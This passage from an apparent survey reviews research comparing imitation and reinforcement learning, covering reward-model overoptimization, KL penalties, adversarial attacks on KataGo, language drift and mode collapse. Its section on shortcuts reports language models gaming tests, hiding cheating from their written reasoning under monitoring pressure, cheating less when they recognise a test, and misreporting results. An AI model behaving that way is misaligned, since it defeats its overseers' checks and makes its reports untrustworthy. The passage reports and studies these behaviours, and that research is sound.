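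The formula would put the two summary models about 127 Elo points apart. That gap depends on how much readers agree about summaries as well as on how good the summaries are. Even when comparing two games, equal Elo gaps need not mean equal differences in skill, because the better player wins less often in a game with more luck.

### Why imitation falls short of the people it copies

One reason is that errors compound, as Irpan noted about AlphaStar. A mistake can take the policy into positions that the human data barely cover. If a policy made such a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, it would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through 200 moves of Go without one, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000 decisions in StarCraft II. RL gives the policy practice in the situations that its own mistakes create.

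Imitation also copies a player's moves without the planning behind them. The clearest evidence comes from Maia, a family of chess models that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released in 2020. Each model learned to predict the moves of online players in one rating band, without search. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of Elo points below them. The models also improve much less from one band to the next than the players do. The main exception is bullet chess, where people have very little time to calculate.

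Adding a short search to the models supports the same conclusion. With 50 simulations per move, the best setting raised accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1100 only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent, but raised it from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for players rated around 1900. This suggests that stronger players' moves depend more on looking ahead.

The weakest Maia models, by contrast, seem to play better than the people they copy. This happens at a low *temperature*, which makes a policy favor its most likely actions. Suppose 60 percent of weak players find the right move in some position, while the rest make various mistakes. A policy that always plays the most common move will always be right there. Choosing the most common move removes individual mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that most players share or replace a strong player's calculation.

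Mixing players of different strength is also a problem, because the clone learns what Mathieu and colleagues call "a smoothed version of all the policies" behind its data. Leaving out the weaker players did not help, because it left too few games. A clone trained on 2.8 million recordings by players rated above 3,500 won 84 percent of its games against a strong built-in bot. A clone trained on only the 65,000 recordings by players rated above 6,000 won 65 percent. The best result, 89 percent, came from training on the full set and then on about 22,000 wins by top players.

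### Reward without new games

Reward can improve on imitation even if the agent never plays a new game during training. In *offline RL*, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Mathieu and colleagues applied it to 1.4 million StarCraft II games between people. One of their methods had three steps:

1. A policy learned to imitate the players.
2. A value network learned to predict the winner from positions in the same games.
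3. Starting from the imitation policy, training made a recorded action more likely if the player's predicted chances improved after it, and less likely if they got worse.

A second agent imitated people but also used the value network to search ahead during play. The offline RL agents won 90 to 93 percent of their games against a version of AlphaStar's imitation agent trained to play all three races.

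Reward did help, but much of the margin behind the 90 percent figure came from better imitation. The old imitation agent had an Elo rating of 1,171 and the new one 1,380, so the new one should win about 77 percent of games between them without any RL. Further training only on top players' wins, which is a simple use of the reward, raised the new clone to 1,485. The offline RL agents rated between 1,548 and 1,578, so they should win only about 59 to 63 percent of games against that clone.

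Many other offline methods failed. When the value network evaluated the changing policy instead of the human players, the agent improved at first and then got worse. Training on the results of search made the policy collapse onto a few actions whose value the network overestimated. Like Jaques and colleagues' chatbots, the agent could not correct such errors by trying the actions. AlphaStar's final version, which played new games during training, was rated about 1,400 points above the best offline agent, but it also used several orders of magnitude more computing power and had a separate network for each race.

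### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A language model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it if it can try often enough. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The example below averages this over two problems.

| Model | Correct on A | Correct on B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
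|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | 86% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL nearly triples the score on a single attempt, but by the eighth attempt the base model is ahead because it can still solve problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on difficult mathematics problems. On test problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent over 450 training steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and an RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

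With that many attempts, a model can reach some right answers by luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems and usually found at least one sound solution from the base model. They conclude that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning.

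The base model does not always score higher. On MATH500, an easier test, 150 steps of RL raised pass@1 from 34.5 to 74.4 percent and pass@256 from 96.2 to 97.2 percent. Imitating a stronger reasoning model improved results at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, so in that case imitation added abilities that reward training had not.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the narrowing partly to sampling. RL can reward a correct answer only if the model produces it during training. An answer with a 1 percent probability has only about a 15 percent chance of appearing in a group of 16, so the reward mostly goes to solutions that are already common. Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty, which might be expected to protect rare solutions, with a weight of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much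 lower.

GRPO learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to use them. In each of three rounds, the model imitated a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its own limit, and was then trained with RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

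### Replies and newer results

NVIDIA's ProRL team replied to Yue and colleagues that longer RL can make a model solve problems that its starting version misses even when sampled many times. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether RL can add such abilities, using a task where they knew exactly what the model had seen. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings, one step at a time. They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step.

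The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a".

Imitating the model's own successful attempts worked faster than RL at first but then leveled off. Successful attempts sometimes contained invalid steps, and imitation copied those too. RL also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps common in failures. Training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits produced a similar expansion. The results on these two tasks don't show how often RL finds such shortcuts in ordinary mathematics.

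Other evidence for new abilities depends on smaller values of k. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after RL than its base model did with 16. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after supervised fine-tuning mainly concentrated existing ability. But a base model can take longer than that to catch up. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems:

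| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

A test that stopped at 32 attempts would have missed the tie at 256. In a small test of a larger Qwen model, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the RL version was ahead with only a few attempts but had fallen behind by the 64th.

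RL did more than make the base model favor its most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does that, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then generated each answer with the base model, but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens but recovered about 90 percent of the gain in pass@1. The combination also reached 67.5 percent at pass@256, significantly more than the RL model, so it improved accuracy without losing as much variety as the RL model did.

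Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. When answers had to fit within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished in time. With a large enough token limit, it came mainly from being right more often on problems that both models could finish. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. Of the 144 physics problems that seemed to be solved only by an RL model, 3.5 percent held up on closer examination.

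For single exam-style questions, most of this evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim that ordinary RL improves reliability much more than it expands coverage. The string-rewriting experiment shows that this is not a general limit on RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also finds that RL can teach behavior that the base model has a negligible probability of producing, provided the reward is accurate and gives feedback often enough.

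On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability in practice. A model that gets each of 20 necessary steps right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the task 36 percent of the time.

The base model's lead at high k resembles a result from AlphaGo, whose imitation policy guided search better than its RL policy did, although the RL policy was the stronger player. The two effects may have different causes. Pass@k counts independent answers and assumes a perfect check, while AlphaGo's search used imperfect evaluations to decide which moves to examine further. Silver and colleagues did not report whether the RL policy had stopped proposing good moves.

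## Exploiting a true reward and exploiting a learned one

How far a reward can diverge from what its designers wanted depends on its source. In Go, the rules define the reward, and winning is the goal itself. In many video games, and in most training with verifiable rewards, a program computes a proxy for the goal, such as points scored or tests passed. In RLHF, a reward model estimates what people would prefer.

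In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an OpenAI agent that exploited the score in a boat-racing game. The agent was trained on the game's points, which players collect by hitting targets along the course. It steered in circles, hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites this case as an example of a misspecified reward. The game counted the points correctly, but they did not measure progress around the course.

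In Go, there is no such gap between the reward and the goal, because the agent is rewarded for winning the game. An agent can still win by means that people consider unfair, which is why AlphaStar's designers limited how fast it could act. A more serious problem is that an agent learns only from the games it plays, so training may never correct its mistakes in positions that those games seldom reach.

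### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns through self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained *adversaries*, programs meant only to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

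The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Those rules gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained some of the adversary's stones. Training this adversary took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

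A second adversary, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
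|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

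KataGo's weakness came from the games it trained on, not from its reward. If self-play had often produced these rings, KataGo would have lost games because of them and learned to avoid them. KataGo trained against itself, without the exploiter agents that AlphaStar's league used to expose such weaknesses during training.

### Three attempts at defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two alternatives in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternative switched nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through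 local patterns, with a vision transformer.

| Defense | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
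| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

Defending against a known attack was easy, but each defended program lost to newly trained adversaries. Training the separate adversary in the sixth row took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its opponent. The defenses still made attacks harder, and that adversary won only 4 percent of games when its opponent ran 4,096 simulations per move.

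The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that plays only against itself may have little incentive to explore unusual positions. None of these programs was penalized for departing from human play, so the results do not show whether such a penalty would help.

### The overoptimization law

With a learned reward, unfamiliar behavior causes trouble even without an opponent looking for mistakes, because training itself moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project replaced human labelers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion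 parameters, on the large model's labels. They then trained language models to score well on a small reward model and used the large one to measure their "true" reward.

They compared RL with *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the policy before optimization, and set its true reward to zero. The results fit

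RL: true reward = d·(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n: true reward = d·(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In both cases the true reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With best-of-n, the true reward returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

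With larger reward models, the true reward began to fall later. In the RL experiments, a hardly changed with the reward model's size, but b steadily shrank. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

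Random errors in the reward cannot easily explain these curves. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Any gain in the score is then half noise and half true reward, so the true reward keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

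Fresh comparisons should therefore help, as they did in the Atari experiments, where some frozen reward models failed. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the true reward. At the distance where true reward would peak in a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. This is an extrapolation from the formula, not an experimental result.

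### Did a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, adding a penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably raise the true reward. The penalty's effect on the true reward was the same as that of ending training sooner.

The penalty is still useful, since a policy that stops near the peak is better than one that goes far past it. But the developer has to know where the peak is to choose the penalty's weight or decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. Their RL algorithm also limited how far each update could move from a recent policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

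Later work found the same pattern in *direct alignment* methods, which train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

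The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law, and works toward one. Gao and colleagues' experiments also leave out human labeling errors, because they defined the large reward model's judgments as correct.

### When a few wrong scores are enormous

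Researchers justify a KL penalty by assuming that a policy near the reference cannot gain much from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference policy gives an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. For comparison, a light tail would have probability exp(−t). A new policy follows the reference most of the time but occasionally gives an extremely high-scoring answer. In both rows below, this raises the average score by at least about 10 points.

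| Extreme answers | How often the new policy gives them | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Score above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |

With the light tail, the gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference policy, however extreme the scores are. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks toward zero as the scores get higher. If the extreme scores are errors, the new policy receives a very high score from the reward model and stays very close to the reference, but is hardly any more useful.

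A larger β does not solve this. In the exact solution from the first section, Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

In practice, a language model can write only finitely many answers of limited length, so the scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail, though they could still behave as if they had one over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two open reward models, and most of their tests suggested light tails. They also searched for nonsense text that would score unusually well. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.026.

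Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value indefinitely if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that the errors are independent in practice, and a reward model that increasingly overrates long answers violates this assumption. Light tails therefore do not rule out the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked despite imperfect rewards.

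A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, prevents the failure in the theorem. Even with an unbounded reward, the low-KL policy is only one of many that score well, and training might find a different one.

### When the reference only imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, about the reference policy rather than the size of the reward's errors. A developer may trust people to avoid certain actions, but the penalty compares the agent with an imitation of those people.

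Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is a close copy by the usual measure of imitation. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet the reverse KL from the agent to the person is infinite.

A good imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to treat many actions as possible because it has not seen what the person would do there. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that the person will behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event cannot contradict this explanation.

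If that explanation has weight w when the event occurs, an agent can follow it from then on while diverging from the imitator by at most log(1/w) nats in total. This limit does not grow with time, because each step the agent takes is further evidence for the explanation and so raises the probability the imitator assigns to the next step. For a weight of 1 in 22,000, the limit is about 10 nats, as much as Ziegler and colleagues once allowed for a single short continuation. More human data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

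The theorem shows that such a policy exists but not that RL would find it, and real language models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues therefore also trained an agent with a KL penalty toward Mixtral, an open base model. They found that Mixtral tended to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviors and that the agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment did not confirm another part of their argument, that the policies earning the most reward are simple.

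### Other ways to stay close

Limiting *total variation distance* instead of reverse KL can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. If a trusted policy never takes a harmful action, an agent can take it 5 percent of the time at a distance of only 0.05, whereas the reverse KL would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation can therefore fail even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

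Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed comparing how often two policies reach each situation instead of comparing their choices within situations. A small change in steering can take a car off the road and change nearly everything that happens afterward. Kwa and colleagues agree that a penalty on choices can miss this difference, but point out that a KL penalty on situations also fails when errors are heavy-tailed.

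Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL divergence but using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what that person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes such an imitator and proves a limit on its KL divergence from the demonstrator, in the direction that matters here. The limit grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average divergence per step shrinks. An exact version would require an impractical amount of computation, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea.

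### Shortcuts in current language models

A program that checks answers gives a bounded reward, but it may accept a shortcut, such as code that recognizes the tests. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and cheats successfully once in 100. With a very small penalty weight β, the best policy keeps those relative odds, so it would cheat in 99 percent of its answers. The penalty would not discourage cheating, because the original model was already more likely to pass by cheating than by solving the problem.

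Developers can also penalize shortcuts directly, but the effect depends on what the penalty measures. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

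In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and observes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents to make it better at exploiting rewards, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Around the time the model began cheating successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts, its rate of misaligned behavior rose on all six of the study's evaluations. In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged cheating, and misaligned behavior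 did not increase.

Imitation can spread cheating too. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model's rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent after it was fine-tuned on examples of cheating that caused minor harm. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the model may not have had to generalize far.

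The newest models seem to cheat less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on a benchmark still in development. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next-lowest rate, about 30 percent.

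Part of that improvement may come from Fable 5.2 recognizing when it is being tested. In one task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls these results very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, which at first made the cheating look like a grading error.

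## Loss of variety and of human style

Reward training can make a policy less like people in two separate ways. It can reduce variety, leaving the policy with fewer strategies or different answers. The policy can also lose human style, so that it does things people would not do or cannot understand. A chatbot that gives everyone the same well-written reply has lost only variety. Two bots that bargain in a private code may still exchange many different messages, but they have lost human style because no person could join in. KL divergence from human behavior rises in both cases, so the two losses are easy to confuse.

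### Negotiation bots that drifted from English

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots at Facebook to bargain in English. Two players divided five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If they reached no deal, both scored zero. A network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then trained with RL, using its score as the reward. Lewis and colleagues write that this combination builds on game programs such as AlphaGo.

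When both bots learned at once, they diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so words could change their meaning as long as both bots changed together. The researchers froze one bot after imitation, which forced the other to stay understandable to a partner trained only on human dialogues. They also made one imitation update on those dialogues after every four RL updates.

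Some drift remained. *Perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on held-out human messages. The forward KL from human text to the model therefore grew by the logarithm of the ratio, about 0.07 nats per token. The researchers point out that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

The loss was clearer when the bots negotiated with people. Two of the bots in the table also drafted 10 replies, simulated five continuations of each and sent the most promising reply.

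| Bot | Score against the imitation bot | Deals reached with people | Score with people, deals only | Score with people, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| RL | 7.1 | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Imitation, looking ahead | 7.3 | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| RL, looking ahead | 8.3 | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

RL improved the score against the frozen partner but lowered the average score with people when failed negotiations are counted as zero. Repeating the same demand worked well on the imitation bot, but people often walked away, even though this earned them nothing. The bot that combined RL with lookahead also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated its partners. In the human data such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the bot may have learned that they make acceptance more likely. Freezing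 the partner kept the bots' English mostly fluent, but it did not teach them to use that English as people do or show them which tactics people would tolerate.

### Mixing imitation with self-play

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, distinguishes drift in sentence structure, in the meaning of words, and in how messages are interpreted. In the last kind, called *pragmatic drift*, a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until people interpret their messages differently than they do. It resembles the private conventions that Diplomacy agents developed in self-play.

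Text can stay natural and still lose its intended meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that had to pass a sentence along through translation. When the agents were rewarded only for successful communication, their wording became repetitive. Adding a constraint that favored natural-sounding text led them to overuse common grammatical words. Also tying the messages to images preserved the intended meaning best and led to the most successful communication. A KL penalty toward a language model resembles the naturalness constraint because it rewards likely wording, whether or not that wording is accurate.

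Other researchers built on the mixture that Lewis and colleagues had used. In *supervised self-play*, agents alternate between imitating human data and practicing with each other. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) compares it with a method in which, in each generation, agents practice together and fresh copies then learn by imitating their messages. The test was a toy game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener tries to reconstruct it. The agents started with a vocabulary that was about 65 percent correct. After ordinary interactive training, listeners sometimes reconstructed the right object from a wrong description, a sign that the words had changed meaning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) then combined the two methods.

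### Reasoning that people cannot follow

The language of reasoning models can drift too. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a stranger example from the research group METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose hidden reasoning contained fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." A milder example, which imitates the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," meaning that only owners can merge.

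Sullivan and Koller define drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the model, counting both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that RL on answers alone allows unlimited drift, while supervised training keeps it below a fixed limit. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The last result does not mean that a capable model has to become unreadable, because this measure of drift also counts lost variety. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time and a model 99.9 percent. Even if the model's reasoning is exactly what people write when they reach the same answer, the drift is about 2.1 nats. At 99.9999 percent it is 4.9 nats, and it keeps growing as errors disappear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They respond that if a model writes the same faulty reasoning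 as people but then gives the right answer, the reasoning no longer means what it used to. They do not establish how much drift a useful level of reward requires.

Their experiments give more direct evidence about style. RL caused more drift than supervised training when the base model could not already do a task. Separate RL runs from the same model and data also developed different language, so one model might be unable to monitor another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

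For open models, the evidence of unreadable reasoning is weaker than it first seemed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense before returning to a coherent final answer. An AI judge gave R1's reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.3 on 100 science questions. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but a different hosting company for R1. The average score fell to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20 percent to zero. Wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 29 percent, so the first host had probably been running the model badly. Jose found the repeat convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions.

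*What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes unreadable reasoning in OpenAI's models that is difficult to reproduce in open ones. An AI judge may also miss the problem. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers define legibility inconsistently, and reasoning that is coherent at each point can still skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

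### How a small reward difference removes an answer

Variety can disappear even when every answer is in perfect English. By the formula in the first section, a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β). Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β. If B earns just 0.1 more, the result depends heavily on β:

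| β | Change in B's odds | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.0455 | × 9 | 50% |
| 0.02 | × 148 | 94% |
| 0.001 | × 10⁴³ | Almost exactly 100% |

Both answers might be good, and the 0.1 might be noise in a reward model, but both stay in regular use only when β is within a narrow range.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that the optimal policy under common training objectives is narrow, so even perfect optimization and unlimited computing power would not prevent the loss of variety. They call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. With graded rewards and a weak KL penalty, the top answer gets nearly all the probability. When correct answers earn equal rewards, a rare one stays rare relative to a common one. Switching from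 reverse to forward KL does not reliably fix either problem.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the runs across a range of β. That answer was usually "1", which the base model already preferred.

This collapse is stronger than the formula alone predicts, since "2" should have kept its old share relative to "1". Something in the training process must have removed "2", unless the base model almost never wrote it.

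### Why equally good answers drift apart

As described earlier, a policy gradient can let a common answer crowd out a rarer, better one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens between equally good answers. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the logarithm of the odds of answer i over answer j changes at the rate

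p(i)·A(i) − p(j)·A(j)

where p is an answer's current probability and A is its reward minus the average reward. Two correct answers have the same A, so the one with the larger p pulls ahead.

For example, suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, and the only wrong answer starts at 60 percent. Both correct answers earn the same reward. If training follows this equation exactly, without a penalty, the odds between them still grow from 3 to 1 at the start to 8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90 percent, and to 24 to 1 at 99 percent.

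*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling noise has a similar effect. Suppose two equally good answers each have a probability of 50 percent, and chance makes one of them more common in a batch. Training on that batch might move the odds to 60–40 or, with equal probability, to 40–60. Each answer's average probability is still 50 percent, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The updated policy generates the next batch, so these random shifts accumulate. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, expected entropy falls even if every answer earns a reward of −1, which might seem to push the policy away from its most likely answers.

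### When the KL penalty does preserve variety

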